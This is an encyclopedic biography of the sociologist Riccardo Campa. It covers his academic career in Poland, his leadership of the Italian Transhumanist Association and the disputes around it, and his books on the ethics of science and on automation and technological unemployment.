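# Riccardo Campa: sociologist at the Jagiellonian University and organizer of Italian transhumanism

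## Education and university career in Italy and Poland

Riccardo Campa (born in Mantua on 4 May 1967) is an Italian sociologist and philosopher who has spent his academic career in Poland. He is a professor at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, where he also directs a research centre for the history of ideas and edits a journal on the subject. He specialises in the sociology of science, which studies science as a social institution with its own norms, rewards and conflicts. Outside the university he is best known for co-founding the Associazione Italiana Transumanisti (AIT), the Italian Transhumanist Association, in 2004. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use science and technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and restricted mental capacity.

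Most of the published information about Campa's training comes from his own author notes and two essays he wrote in Polish about his doctoral supervisor. An official record confirms his title of professor, the last step of his academic career, and the degree below it.

### From Bologna to Toruń

Campa earned two degrees at the University of Bologna, in political science in 1990 and in philosophy in 1994, according to AbeBooks' *Riccardo Campa*, the fullest of the author notes. In *Jak ja i Lech Witkowski poznaliśmy się i doceniliśmy się* ("How Lech Witkowski and I met and came to appreciate each other", written in 2022 or later), he recalls that philosophy of science already interested him in his first year of political science, but that Italy did not let students pursue two degrees at once.

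In his political science thesis, on the methodology of historical research, he built a probabilistic model from Markov chains and applied it to international relations. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Such a model could, for example, treat two countries as moving between peace, tension and war with fixed probabilities at each step. The work gave him an interest in formal systems, and for his philosophy degree he specialised in the logic of normative systems, which deals with reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

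He was an officer of the Guardia di Finanza, the Italian financial police, in 1991 and 1992. He then worked as a journalist for *La Voce di Mantova* until 1996, mostly reporting from the courts.

His police job first took him to Poland in August 1992, on an exchange visit to Sopot, and he went back several times. On one of these trips a philosophy student told him about Lech Witkowski, an Italian-speaking philosopher of science who was then dean of the humanities faculty at the Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. Budnyk (2024), in *In Search of New Concepts*, describes Witkowski as a philosopher, cultural critic, sociologist and educator. Campa visited him in Toruń and proposed a doctorate. Witkowski was willing to accept a thesis in Italian, but Campa decided to write in English. He went first to the London School of Economics, partly to improve his English and partly because Karl Popper,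 Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, whom he considered the three greatest philosophers of science of the time, had taught there.

In London, Campa settled on the question of whether the rules that philosophers had laid down for science had a moral element as well as a methodological one. He was interested above all in the rules of the logical positivists of the Vienna Circle and, after them, Popper and Lakatos. The question came from his reading of Robert K. Merton, the American sociologist who did much to found the sociology of science. Merton held that scientists share an ethos, a set of norms that includes universalism. This norm requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal standards, whatever the nationality or status of the person making it. Campa took from Merton the idea that such norms are both methodological and moral. They help scientists find the truth, but a scientist has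 to believe in them before using them as a technique.

Among the library's books on Merton, Campa found one by the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka, *Robert K. Merton: An Intellectual Profile* (1986). Poland also had the Lwów–Warsaw School of logic and philosophy, and Popper had borrowed his criterion of truth from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. Campa gave up his newspaper job and moved to Toruń on 1 October 1996.

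Campa's 1996 scholarship probably came from the Polish foreign ministry, though the sources are not quite clear. In his own essay, Campa attributes it to the foreign minister of the "PRL", the Polish People's Republic. The state had dropped that name at the end of 1989, so the label is a slip, but he is unlikely to have confused the Polish ministry with the Italian one. The note on AbeBooks mentions only a scholarship from "the Ministry of Foreign Affairs", which an Italian reader would naturally take to mean Italy's.

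### The doctorate under Lech Witkowski

Witkowski supervised the thesis from 1996 to 1999. Campa had planned to start from Merton's ideas and go on to the methodological and ethical norms of science in general, but Witkowski told him to do the groundwork first and devote the whole dissertation to Merton. Witkowski also proposed the title, which translates as "The epistemological dimension of Robert Merton's sociology" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge), and got him a copy of the Sztompka book.

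Witkowski also advised Campa to look beyond authors who wrote in English. Histories of twentieth-century philosophy of science usually run from the Vienna Circle to its critics Popper, Lakatos, Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn. Witkowski pointed out that Federigo Enriques in Italy, Gaston Bachelard in France, Ludwik Fleck in Poland and Ferdinand Gonseth in Switzerland had independently reached similar conclusions: that facts are not simply there for scientists to record, and that science advances more through upheavals in its theories and concepts than by accumulating results. Campa also saw this as confirming Merton's argument that discoveries are typically "multiples", made by several people in different places once a culture is ready for them.

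The lesson Campa has stressed most consistently is that researchers need to combine ideas from different national cultures and disciplines. He argued for this mainly from his own life in *Na skrzyżowaniach kultur i dyscyplin* ("At the intersections of cultures and disciplines"), a chapter in a volume honouring Witkowski (Campa, 2008). His publications suggest that he followed the advice himself. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Riccardo Campa*, a biographical note that seems to date from between 2006 and 2008, lists essays on Enriques and Fleck. It also lists a piece whose Italian title means "Critical rationalism as the ethical code of science", a topic very close to the question that Witkowski had made him postpone.

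Campa and Witkowski disagreed, at times sharply, about postmodernism. Campa arrived in Toruń as a critical rationalist who held, with Popper, that scientific theories are fallible conjectures which researchers improve by criticising and testing them. He rejected both the positivist belief that scientific method delivers certain and final truths and the relativist belief that nobody can really know anything because reality is a social construction. Witkowski shared his objections to positivism but was friendlier to postmodernism. After meeting the Italian philosopher Gianni Vattimo in Warsaw, the two argued about postmodernism on the train back to Toruń, and Campa insisted that science needed defending against relativists more than against dogmatic scientists.

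Campa later moved somewhat closer to his supervisor's position. He says he went from defending science without any "ifs" and "buts" to defending it with some. By his account, his philosophy hardly changed, and he still thinks inquiry needs a minimum of realism, a truth to aim at even if no one can be certain of having reached it. But his picture of scientists, which he had formed as a young man from the books of great scientists and philosophers, did change. After years inside universities, he concluded that laboratories and departments were full of researchers who treated the latest findings as beyond dispute and ridiculed alternatives without examining them. His recent essays therefore criticise scientific dogmatism as well as postmodernism. The 2022 title "The Pandemic, The Return of Positivism, and the Forgotten Lesson of Critical Rationalism", listed in Orbis Idearum's *Riccardo Campa*,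 reflects this new emphasis. He credits Witkowski with an important part in the change, though he admits that he needed several years to absorb some of the ideas and to recognise him as a master.

Merton liked that an Italian philosopher was writing a dissertation at a Polish university about an American sociologist, and he called this a real case of universalism in practice.

The sociologists Sztompka and Andrzej Zybertowicz of Toruń reviewed the thesis. Sztompka was enthusiastic, and Zybertowicz reached a positive verdict with some criticisms. Campa received the doctorate in 1999. Biographical notes differ on its discipline, and it is unclear from them which one the diploma names. AbeBooks lists a PhD in epistemology, while Lifeboat Foundation lists a PhD in sociology from the same university in the same year. The difference probably comes from the thesis itself. Campa writes that he began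 it as a work of epistemology and gradually moved into the sociology of science. The Toruń university press lists the book published under almost the same title, *Epistemological Dimensions of Robert Merton's Sociology* (2001), under sociology.

### The Jagiellonian University

After his doctorate, Campa saw no clear prospect of a job in Toruń, where Zybertowicz headed the institute of sociology. He turned to Sztompka in Kraków, who was by then president of the International Sociological Association. Campa credits his appointment at the Jagiellonian University to Sztompka's generosity and to letters of recommendation from the Argentine-Canadian philosopher Mario Bunge and Merton. In his letter, Merton introduced himself to the director of the university's institute of sociology as an honorary doctor of the university and did not mention his emeritus chair at Columbia.

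Campa dates all this to 2002 and says he has worked at the institute ever since. The shorter account on AbeBooks has the university hiring him "then", after the doctorate, and doesn't mention the gap of about three years.

His teaching has continued to combine philosophy and sociology. The Jagiellonian institute of sociology belongs to the university's faculty of philosophy, and Campa teaches compulsory philosophy courses there to undergraduates and master's students, along with optional courses in science and technology studies. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he also taught a course on the sociology and psychology of terrorism in earlier years. The journal Studia Humana calls him a "philosopher and sociologist" in its short contributor profile, *Riccardo Campa*.

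According to Lifeboat Foundation, he held a NATO research fellowship in the academic year 2004–2005 to study the ethical aspects of scientific and technological development. The only source for what followed is the note on AbeBooks. According to it, he received his habilitation, the Polish degree above the doctorate, in 2009 (the English text has only "a qualification in Sociology") and began working with the Italian defence ministry's Military Center for Strategic Studies in 2010. In 2022 Giulio Tremonti, a former Italian finance minister, invited him to join the Aspen Institute's community of Italian talents abroad.

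According to the same note, he received the Medal of the Commission of National Education, a Polish decoration for services to education, in November 2020. The note wrongly names the commission as the body that awarded it. The commission was an eighteenth-century institution, founded in 1773, and the medal only bears its name. The education minister confers the medal. University of Silesia's *Medals of Commission of National Education for employees* (2020), an announcement from the month before, reports that the minister, Dariusz Piontkowski, decided to give it to a group of academics in Katowice. There is no particular reason to doubt that Campa received the medal.

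### Polish ranks and the title of professor

Notes about Campa describe him as "professor", "professor extraordinarius", "associate professor" and "full professor". Most of the variation comes from the Polish academic system, which separates degrees, jobs and titles more strictly than English-speaking countries do.

The doctorate is the first research degree and the habilitation is the second. A scholar earns the habilitation with a substantial body of research done after the doctorate, and it qualifies the holder for senior academic posts. People who have it write "dr hab." before their names. A university may then employ them as professors, but this is a post at that university only. The Jagiellonian University staff page *dr hab. Piotr Borowiec, prof. UJ* shows the Polish form, with the degree before the name and the post, professor of the Jagiellonian University, after it.

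Until a reform in 2018, this post was usually called *profesor nadzwyczajny*, literally "extraordinary professor". Its holders ranked below "ordinary" professors, and the common English equivalent is "associate professor". The highest step is the title of professor, which the President of Poland confers and the holder keeps when changing employer.

Campa's career history explains the titles in older descriptions of him. Alibris' *Riccardo Campa* calls him "Professor Extraordinarius of Sociology of Science and Technology". *Campa, Riccardo 1967-*, an entry in the German theological database IxTheo, gives the same rank in German, *Außerordentlicher Professor*, and translates it as associate professor. The database last changed that entry in November 2021, before he had the presidential title. Lifeboat Foundation calls him "Professor of Sociology" in a text that apparently predates his habilitation,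 when he held only a doctorate, so "professor" there probably just means a university teacher.

President Andrzej Duda conferred the title of professor on Campa by a decision of 24 July 2023. Monitor Polski, the government gazette, published the decision, *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej w sprawie nadania tytułu profesora* (2023), on 6 September 2023 as item 927. It lists 59 people, eleven of them in the social sciences. Campa is number 33 and one of two people in the discipline of sociological sciences. His entry reads "dr hab. Riccardo Campa", which confirms that he had a habilitation but does not date it.

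According to the note on AbeBooks, which gives the same day in July, the president "elevated him to the academic ordinariate". The phrase reflects Italian usage, in which an *ordinario* is a full professor. Strictly speaking, Duda gave Campa a title, while the university was responsible for appointing him to a full professor's post. His current profile at Orbis Idearum lists him as full professor of sociology.

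Campa's professorial title was formally conferred on 24 July 2023. The presidential ceremony can take place much later. Wrocław University of Economics and Business' *Prof. Marek Kośny received a professorial nomination from the President* describes a case in which the formal conferral came in June 2024 and the ceremony at the palace in April 2025.

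## Founding and leading the Italian Transhumanist Association

Campa helped to set up the Italian Transhumanist Association (AIT) within about three years of starting work at the Jagiellonian University. The AIT was the Italian chapter of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), the movement's international umbrella body, later renamed Humanity+. Campa's author note names him as the founder and gives the year as 2004. James Hughes, a former executive director of the WTA, instead wrote that a group including Campa and Giulio Prisco, a physicist and computer scientist from Naples, founded the AIT in 2005. His account appeared in *Stefano Vaj and the Complicated Politics of Italian Transhumanism* (2009), published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank.

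The two dates may refer to different events, such as the first meetings of an informal group and its formal registration some months later, but only a statute or registration record could confirm that. Hughes is probably right that there were several founders, since he sat on the WTA board with Prisco and had no obvious reason to credit more people than deserved it. But Campa was clearly the leading figure, and even the people who later left the AIT in protest called him its "founder and president".

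Campa was president until at least November 2010. He also served on the WTA's board of directors from 2006 to 2008 and was a fellow of the IEET. His speaker's note for a 2010 conference, which an Italian blog reproduced in *Transumanisti Transvision Ottobre 2010 SPEAKERS anteprima* (2010), lists the presidency and the fellowship.

### The 2008 manifesto

The AIT attracted a lot of press for a small association, and some of it was hostile. The Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire* called its members dangerous extremists, and a foundation held a conference against transhumanism. Campa describes this coverage in the association's *Italian Transhumanist Manifesto*, which was partly a response to it. The national board unanimously approved the text on 11 February 2008.

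A note in the manifesto lists Campa as its compiler and acknowledges suggestions and amendments from members, especially Giuseppe Lucchini, Alberto Masala, Prisco and Stefano Vaj. Vaj, a lawyer and writer who became the AIT's national secretary, later said that he had co-drafted the manifesto and translated it into English. The Italian original has only Campa's name under the title, and he writes there that one person drafted it after long discussions with members. The Italian and English versions differ in places, and one difference bears on the split described below.

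Campa reduces transhumanism to the idea that it is possible and desirable to move from blind evolution to self-directed evolution, in which humans deliberately steer their own development. He argues that this is not against nature, because nothing technology can do falls outside the laws of physics and biology, and humans have always partly made themselves through a long process of self-domestication. This is a good reply to people who think that human nature is fixed. But if nothing people do can be unnatural, being natural doesn't count in a change's favor, and Campa still has to show separately that the change would be good.

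He also separates self-directed evolution from the eugenics of the past. The United States, Nazi Germany and the Scandinavian social democracies sterilised people with hereditary conditions. Campa calls this a primitive and brutal response to a problem that he says new technologies can solve without restricting anyone's freedom to have children. He describes the old eugenics as negative and authoritarian because the state prevented births, whereas transhumanists want parents to be free to choose health and enhancement for themselves and their children. Both programmes aim to improve what people inherit, so the distinction depends on who decides and by what means. It is less clear what protects the children, who cannot choose. The English text mentions the health of descendants, and Campa's *Manifesto dei transumanisti italiani* goes further by giving the unborn child a right to happiness.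 Neither version explains what should happen if the parents' choices conflict with that right.

Much of the manifesto answers three accusations, which Campa connects with real disagreements among transhumanists over politics, religion and science.

The first accusation is elitism. Critics feared that rich people would turn themselves into a superhuman species and abandon or enslave everyone else, turning class struggle into a struggle between species. Some added that transhumanists wanted to put chips under people's skin so that governments could control them. Campa replied with a WTA poll in which 47% of members placed themselves on the left and 20% were libertarians of some kind. He blamed the elitist image on the most radical free-marketeers, who made up about 4%. The poll shows that few transhumanists wanted a superhuman elite, but expensive treatments could still create one, so the manifesto's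 demand for public access to the treatments is a better answer.

The second accusation, cultism, is largely about artificial intelligence. In Campa's summary, transhumanists are preparing for the arrival of a god by building ever more powerful computers and robots. In this account, the machines will one day join into a single network, a supernatural being will enter it, and humans will upload their minds into it. The dead will return as software, and the machine will convert the whole universe into computation. Campa answered that most members were not religious and that only 1% regarded transhumanism as their religion. Ruggiano (2021) still treats transhumanism as a new religion in *Da homo erectus a homo Deus*, an article in an Italian journal on church and state.

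Campa did not want the AIT to be an atheist club either. For him the important division was over whether public institutions should be independent of the church, and he preferred a secular-minded Christian to an atheist who supported clerical power. He saw no prospect of an agreement with the Catholic hierarchy, because it had declared its values non-negotiable.

The third accusation was quackery. Critics said that transhumanists took a brain implant that sends signals to a machine as proof that people would soon live inside computers. They also said that transhumanists took the regular doubling of computing power as proof of an imminent Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. Campa responded by strictly separating science from speculation. The AIT would include a technology in its programme only once it existed and experiments had shown that it worked. He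 refused to base policy on mind uploading or the Singularity, and the association promised to use the word "immortality" much less. He pointed out that only 7% of WTA members believed in earthly immortality, and that even people who never aged would still die in road accidents.

He worried that such hopes could become a new opium of the masses and distract people from technologies they could actually demand, such as in vitro fertilisation, artificial organs and broadband. The English version, unlike the Italian, includes nanobots among the "real or present technologies", which weakens the point a little.

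The manifesto's closing section shows how Campa's philosophy of science entered his politics. He defends a "critical scientism", which treats science as a privileged form of knowledge but not the only one. He claims only that people can know some things with sufficient probability, and contrasts this with the nineteenth-century belief that they can know everything with certainty and the postmodern belief that they can know nothing with certainty. He credits postmodern critics with helping to refine his view, which is close to the position he says he reached after his arguments with Witkowski.

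### Freedom, development and access

The manifesto sets out struggles for access to knowledge and technology, for secular institutions, and for a scientific view of the world. Campa gives by far the most space to access, which he divides into three steps.

The first step is freedom of research and the freedom of individuals to change their own bodies and genes. The AIT's most concrete goal was to repeal or radically reform Law 40 of 2004, which restricted assisted reproduction and stem-cell research in Italy. The second step is development. Campa thought that Italy was fairly advanced in robotics but spent too little on biotechnology and research on ageing, and that extra money would be wasted unless universities became more transparent and meritocratic. The third step is access in the narrower sense, meaning that people's ability to slow down ageing or enhance themselves should not depend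 on income alone.

Campa's main argument for public access is that science is a collective achievement. No company could build a quantum computer without the ideas of Democritus, Galileo and Leibniz, and taxpayers often finance the research. He writes that inventors deserve a reward, but that giving them unlimited control through patents ignores everyone else's contribution. This resembles Merton's view that scientific findings belong to the community.

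Campa also argued, on more practical grounds, that people who lack basic medical care may tolerate their situation partly because the rich also grow old and die. If treatment let some people live in good health to 200 while others died at 70, those excluded might turn to violence. He therefore wanted a working system of access in place before radical treatments arrived, and he proposed providing it through the Italian National Health Service.

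Campa applied the same rule to robotics, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. As long as private companies offered good products at affordable prices, the state and citizens should only keep watch. If the market failed, the AIT would support direct state intervention, even against multinational companies. As a last resort, it would consider socialising the key industries, which he listed as biotechnology, robotics and nanotechnology. He did not explain why he left out AI.

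Campa speculated more freely in a later interview with Beninati (2015), though he stressed several times that he was only discussing hypotheses. He described two ways a machine might become conscious. People might come to understand consciousness and reproduce it deliberately, in which case they could move their own minds into machines, and humans and machines would not be in conflict. Or consciousness might appear unexpectedly as computers became more powerful. He considered this the worst case, since nobody would know whether the machine would be hostile, friendly or indifferent. He thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's dates for the Singularity were too early, and he called himself an agnostic about it because he thought believers risked turning transhumanism into a religion.

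Parts of the interview are also harsher than the manifesto. Campa said that if the citizens of one country choose to "stay human" and their neighbours choose to become superhuman, it is easy to predict who will benefit, because technology brings power. Free access within one country would not prevent the rivalry between nations that he predicts.

### Stefano Vaj and the split

In its discussion of access, the manifesto divides Italian transhumanists into three currents. The extropians emphasise markets and an open society, and the technoprogressives emphasise social justice and state intervention. In the Italian text, the third group is the *sovrumanisti* ("overhumanists"), who favour a communitarian approach based on identity. The English version refers instead to people of a "Nietzschean or postmodern" inclination.

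Campa presented the AIT's programme as a synthesis of all three. He called the market, the state and race the great idols of nineteenth- and twentieth-century ideologies, and said they would lose their central place and become mere instruments of self-directed evolution. This plainly rejects race as a supreme political value, but it does so oddly, because it is hard to see how race could serve as an instrument in the way a market or a state could.

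Vaj was the best-known representative of the third current. Campa offered him the post of national secretary, around the beginning of 2008 according to IEET's *The Complicated Politics of Italian Transhumanism Part 2* (2010). The founders of a rival group, the Network dei Transumanisti Italiani (NTI), wrote that article and said they left because of the appointment. Hughes says Fabio Albertario, a libertarian and a political opponent of Campa and Prisco within the AIT, led about half a dozen people out. The NTI also became a chapter of Humanity+, so Italy had two.

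The NTI's founders alleged that Vaj belonged to a neofascist current that borrowed some of its language from the left, and that the AIT was giving this current a platform. They traced the word *sovrumanismo* to Giorgio Locchi, a writer they described as neofascist and whom Vaj had called his guru. They also noted that Vaj had published his book *Biopolitica* with Società Editrice Barbarossa, which an antisemitism research institute classed as extreme-right.

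They objected that Campa had given Vaj a senior office and that the AIT was publishing writers of the same current, which would lead outsiders to confuse transhumanism with fascism. They said this had already begun. By their account, a short 2008 book by the historian of science Paolo Rossi gave one AIT writer more space than Nick Bostrom, the best-known transhumanist philosopher, and associated the movement with fascism. Their accusation of neofascism was not aimed at Campa, and they wrote that they did not consider the whole AIT neofascist. They did not ask him to expel anyone.

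Vaj rejected the charge in his essay for the IEET. He wrote that he had openly criticised fascist policies and abhorred racial supremacy. He said he had stopped working with GRECE, a French far-right intellectual group, in the early 1980s, when it began to present itself as a "New Right". He considered the manifesto an exact statement of his views, and he accused his critics of guilt by association and of quoting him out of context.

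Hughes, who introduced the essay, took a middle position. He confirmed that Vaj had once directed GRECE's Italian branch and wished Vaj had never been associated with the far right. But he reported that AIT activists, most of them on the left, had examined Vaj closely and found no racialist or authoritarian views, and he was "quite sure" that the right was not infiltrating the AIT. The manifesto had also reassured him, because he read it as the programme of a left-of-centre group. But Hughes was not a neutral judge. Albertario had long accused him of trying to turn the WTA into a socialist organisation. Hughes had also called *Biopolitica* "reassuringly bioliberal", but according to the NTI's founders, he later explained that he had not read it and had relied on people who had.

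Prisco refused to take the NTI's article seriously. In the comments under it, he called it part of a hate campaign against one person and said that he judged political allies by what they supported and did, regardless of labels.

These replies did not really address the complaint about Campa's decisions. The manifesto is good evidence of what the AIT officially stood for, and nothing in it is fascist. But the NTI's founders objected to the people Campa had given office and publicity, and an organisation with a moderate programme can still promote the wrong people. Their case was strongest on the association's own choices, such as the appointment itself, and weakest where it relied on who had recommended Vaj's books.

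Campa's name does not appear among the replies under the article, but one of the NTI's signatories, who wrote as "TecnoUmanista", said that Campa took part in the wider quarrel. According to him, Campa revealed on a WTA mailing list that TecnoUmanista had once voted for Alessandra Mussolini, the dictator's granddaughter. TecnoUmanista confirmed the vote, in Naples in 1993, but said that he had been 18 and had since changed his mind. If this account is accurate, Campa answered at least one critic by attacking the man's own record, which would not have explained why Campa chose Vaj.

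### *Divenire*, the European Front and TransVision

The dispute also concerned the AIT's journal, *Divenire* ("Becoming"), which had published three issues by October 2009. Vaj described it as an academic magazine with a prestigious editorial board and contributors from many backgrounds, including technoprogressives, futurists and libertarians. He saw the growing number of well-known left-wing intellectuals in the issues then in preparation as an answer to the NTI. In their IEET article, the NTI's founders pointed to other contributors, including the French far-right writer Guillaume Faye, whom they described as the guest of honour in the latest issue. Both accounts can be true, since Campa's idea of a synthesis gave the AIT a reason to publish both respected scholars and people from the far right.

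Campa continued to work with Vaj after the split, and in 2009 they started the European Transhumanist Front. Hughes described it as an attempt to connect European groups and promote a more militant, political transhumanism. The NTI's founders disliked the "antagonistic and militaristic" language of its website. The AIT also promoted a quieter European project, Transhumanismus.eu, an online archive of transhumanist thinkers, books, documents and organisations. Its home page described it as fully independent of the association.

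The largest event of Campa's presidency was TransVision 2010, an international transhumanist conference in Milan on 22–24 October. Humanity+ had organised most earlier TransVision conferences. It did not organise this one but allowed the use of the name, according to *TransVision 2010, October 22-24 in Milan* (Prisco, 2010). That announcement, published in July, put the conference under the "executive leadership" of the AIT. In October, *Lincoln Cannon to Present on Transfigurism at TransVision 2010* (2010) named Prisco as the organiser and the AIT as a collaborator. Prisco probably did much of the practical work, but he was also a leading member of the AIT, so the difference may not have meant much.

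The speakers included the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. More than 40 talks were given over the three days, and *Italian futurist and transhumanist movements* (Prisco, 2010) reports that Campa gave two of them. One placed the transhumanist community of the time in its cultural and political context. The other traced modern transhumanism back to Italian Futurism, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's early twentieth-century movement that celebrated speed and machines, and introduced several artists who were trying to revive Futurism. The manifesto had already named Marinetti as a forerunner, along with Francis Bacon, Nietzsche and Trotsky. Although the AIT was secular, the programme also included a remote talk by Lincoln Cannon on combining Mormonism with transhumanism.

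Prisco still called Campa president in his report of November 2010. In an introduction from August 2015, Beninati called him honorary president, but also simply president. Campa therefore probably handed over the presidency between those dates.

It is unclear whether the AIT is still active. In 2021 Ruggiano described it in the present tense, with Campa as honorary president and Vaj as secretary, but part of that description may have been out of date. For example, she counted eleven websites and blogs in the NTI, but an NTI member had already counted twelve in February 2010.

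## Books on science, human evolution and automation

Campa writes books in English and Italian, mainly on the ethics of science, the future evolution of humans, and the effects of robots on work. Catalogues and booksellers also list an older Italian scholar called Riccardo Campa, who wrote on Latin America and political thought, so a book under that name may not be the sociologist's.

Two ideas recur in these books and related articles. One is that knowledge is power, so people who give up a technology leave it to somebody else. The other is that many people built science over many centuries, so its benefits should not go only to a few.

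### Merton's norms and the ethics of science

*Epistemological Dimensions of Robert Merton's Sociology* (2001) grew out of Campa's doctorate and was published in English by the Nicolaus Copernicus University Press in Toruń. It deals with Merton's theory of knowledge, including the norms he thought held science together.

Merton described four of these norms in 1942. Universalism requires impersonal judgement. Communism, which later writers usually call communalism, makes findings common property, so a discoverer can expect recognition but may not keep the result secret or control its use. Disinterestedness means science as an institution should reward contributions to knowledge and discourage fraud and self-promotion, whatever a scientist's private motives. Organised scepticism requires scientists to examine every claim critically and suspend judgement until they have the evidence.

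Campa uses communalism politically. In *Technological Growth and Unemployment* (2014), he calls his version "epistemic communalism" and says that he examined it in depth in his Italian-language book *Etica della scienza pura* ("The ethics of pure science", 2007).

The idea rests on his argument that science is a collective achievement, which he used against patents in the 2008 manifesto. He had already applied it to work in 2006, writing in the Italian socialist journal *Mondoperaio* that it would be unfair to tax workers for research that ends up pushing them to the margins of society.

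This goes well beyond Merton's communalism, which lets other scientists read and build on a result but doesn't give anyone a share of the income from a machine based on it. The point about taxes is stronger, because taxpayers paid for much of the research. But it favours taxpayers in the countries that funded the research, whereas a debt to Democritus, Galileo and Leibniz would seem to benefit everyone in the world. Campa doesn't say which of these groups should receive the income.

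### *Mutare o perire*

Campa's main book on transhumanism is *Mutare o perire. La sfida del transumanesimo* ("Change or perish: the challenge of transhumanism"), a 308-page work in Italian from the Bergamo publisher Sestante. It is sometimes dated 2011, but IEET's *Campa Publishes Book on Transhumanism in Italian* (2010) announced on 26 January 2010 that it had just come out. The institute called it the first monograph on transhumanism published in Italy, but whether that is right depends on how one classifies Stefano Vaj's earlier *Biopolitica*. A second edition of Campa's book followed in 2025.

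*Mutare o perire* covers both the new technologies and the movement that supports them. In *Riccardo Campa, Mutare o perire. La sfida del transumanesimo*, a review for a philosophy journal at the University of Padua, Macelloni (2012) describes the book as an introduction to transhumanism. In her summary, the case for self-directed evolution rests on the claim that human beings have changed continuously throughout history. Campa also analyses bioconservatism, the opposing position that resists using technology to alter human nature, in detail and devotes a chapter to its Catholic side.

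The claim about history doesn't support "or perish", the second half of the title, since a species that has always changed might survive without directing its changes. Campa's better argument, which he makes most clearly in his writing on robots, is that groups that refuse a powerful technology risk domination by groups that accept it. That is a reason to worry about falling behind, but it would apply equally to a technology that made everyone worse off.

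Campa's *La rivincita del paganesimo* ("The revenge of paganism", 2013) is about the pagan roots of the modern world. *Credere nel futuro* ("Believing in the future", 2019) is about the religious side of transhumanism. *L'arte di passeggiare e fare le rivoluzioni* ("The art of strolling and making revolutions") is a sociology of *flânerie*, or wandering through a city and observing it. Prüfer (2020) reviewed the book.

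### Three books on automation

The books on automation are mostly collections of articles. Most of them are mainly about technological unemployment, which occurs when machines take over jobs and there are not enough new jobs elsewhere to replace them.

Peter Lang in Frankfurt published *Humans and Automata* (Campa, 2015), a 165-page book in English. Its five chapters cover robots in relation to engineers, workers, citizens, ethicists and soldiers. Campa assembled it from essays that had already appeared in English or Italian, and updated many of them because robotics was moving quickly. The section headings of the chapter on citizens are almost identical to those of the 2014 article on unemployment.

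In the preface, Campa argues that sociologists should establish facts and causes and can judge whether a policy is a good means to a given end, but that choosing the end is a matter for morality or politics. He adds that the German sociologist Max Weber, whom people often cite for this rule, wanted neutrality mainly in the classroom and allowed scholars to use books and public lectures to discuss what should be done. Campa does so freely in the book, and he also argues that robotic engineering is no more value-free than social policy, since it changes people's lives at least as much.

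*La società degli automi* (Campa, 2017) ("The society of automata") is a 192-page book of essays in Italian, published by D Editore. The essays connect technological unemployment with a citizen's income. The bookseller Maremagnum gives the first word of the subtitle as *Studi*, but Campa cites it as *Saggi*.

D Editore also published *Still Think Robots Can't Do Your Job?* (Campa, 2018), a collection in English that IEET announced on 12 January 2018. In it Campa asks whether artificial intelligence differs in kind from earlier ways of saving labour, and whether societies are ready for a future without jobs. The book includes a short history of the idea of technological unemployment, which *Technological Unemployment. A Brief History of an Idea* (Campa, 2018) traces over four centuries. It also includes a scenario analysis of schooling and jobs, similar to the one in *Automation, Education,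 Unemployment* (Campa, 2017), published in an education journal in Kraków.

### Four scenarios for work and robots

The 2014 article contains Campa's most systematic argument about automation. He complains that futurologists, especially those trained as engineers, treat technology as a cause and society as its effect, and forget that policies also shape technology. Forecasts can also influence events because people act on them, which Merton called the self-fulfilling prophecy. Campa therefore combines several choices and asks what would happen to an industrialised country under each combination.

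Campa considers whether technology grows or declines, whether the political and economic system changes, whether the government directs the process, and who gets the wealth. He selects four outcomes from the possible combinations. He would count the system in the European Union and the United States as changed only if central banks were nationalised and all citizens owned the robotic industries.

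| Scenario | Technology | Political and economic system | Direction | Distribution of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned end of work | Grows | Unchanged | Spontaneous | By the market |
| Planned end of robots | Declines | Radically changed | Programmed | Social redistribution |
| Unplanned end of robots | Declines | Unchanged | Spontaneous | By the market or social redistribution |
| Planned end of work | Grows | Radically changed | Programmed | Social redistribution |

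Campa takes the scenario of an unplanned end of work from the robotics engineer Hans Moravec, who in 1993 predicted four generations of universal robots in the first four decades of this century. Shorter working hours helped societies absorb earlier machines. But with sufficiently capable robots, the working day would have to fall almost to zero to keep everyone employed, and governments can't make companies pay people to do nothing.

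People could move into entertainment and other inessential services, but their customers need money too. Much of that money now comes from people who work in the industries that produce essential goods. When robots replace those people, service workers lose that income, because robots don't spend wages. At the extreme, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can buy. A small class of shareholders would then resemble feudal lords, and the rest of the population would struggle to make a living by serving them. Moravec thought that voters would change the system before things went that far.

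In Campa's scenario of a "planned end of robots", a government bans artificial intelligence to save jobs. The country's products become worse and more expensive than foreign ones, so companies fail and unemployment rises anyway. To prevent this, the government closes its borders to trade. Smugglers then bring in advanced goods, the police have to suppress them, and the country becomes weak compared with its better-equipped neighbours. The only remaining solution is a worldwide ban, which a few dissenting states could defeat. Even a world government opposed to technology would have to destroy the knowledge behind the machines by burning books and arresting scientists, and some curious child would eventually rediscover it.

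This argument is convincing against one country banning AI by itself, but less so against limits in general, because Campa only considers a total ban. A treaty on particular uses of AI could do some good even if some countries didn't join, and it would not require destroying existing knowledge.

**The unplanned end of robots** is an outcome nobody wants, but bad economic policy could produce it. Campa thought that austerity was already deindustrialising Italy and other countries. Generous redistribution could have the same result. If a government taxed robotic industries to give everyone an income, voters would decide the rate, and they might set it too high for companies still facing foreign competition. The companies would fail and the whole population would lose its income. A government without control of its central bank might be unable to rescue them.

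Campa prefers a future he describes as **the planned end of work**. It develops a proposal by the American engineer James Albus, which Moravec had taken up, to give all citizens shares in trusts that own automated industries. In Moravec's version, people receive shares at birth and live on the dividends. Their incomes depend on how well the companies perform, so voters can't simply raise them, and choosing good managers becomes more important than choosing good members of parliament. Markets and competition remain, but almost everyone owns shares.

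Campa prefers it because he thinks it is the only strategy seriously aimed at distributing automation's benefits widely, and because he considers it the fairest, for the reasons he gave in *Mondoperaio*. He also denies that a life with little work is utopian, citing the sociologist Juliet Schor's figures for the Middle Ages, including an estimate that whole peasant families worked no more than 150 days a year on their land. That estimate leaves out any work they did elsewhere, so it is weaker evidence of leisure than it looks.

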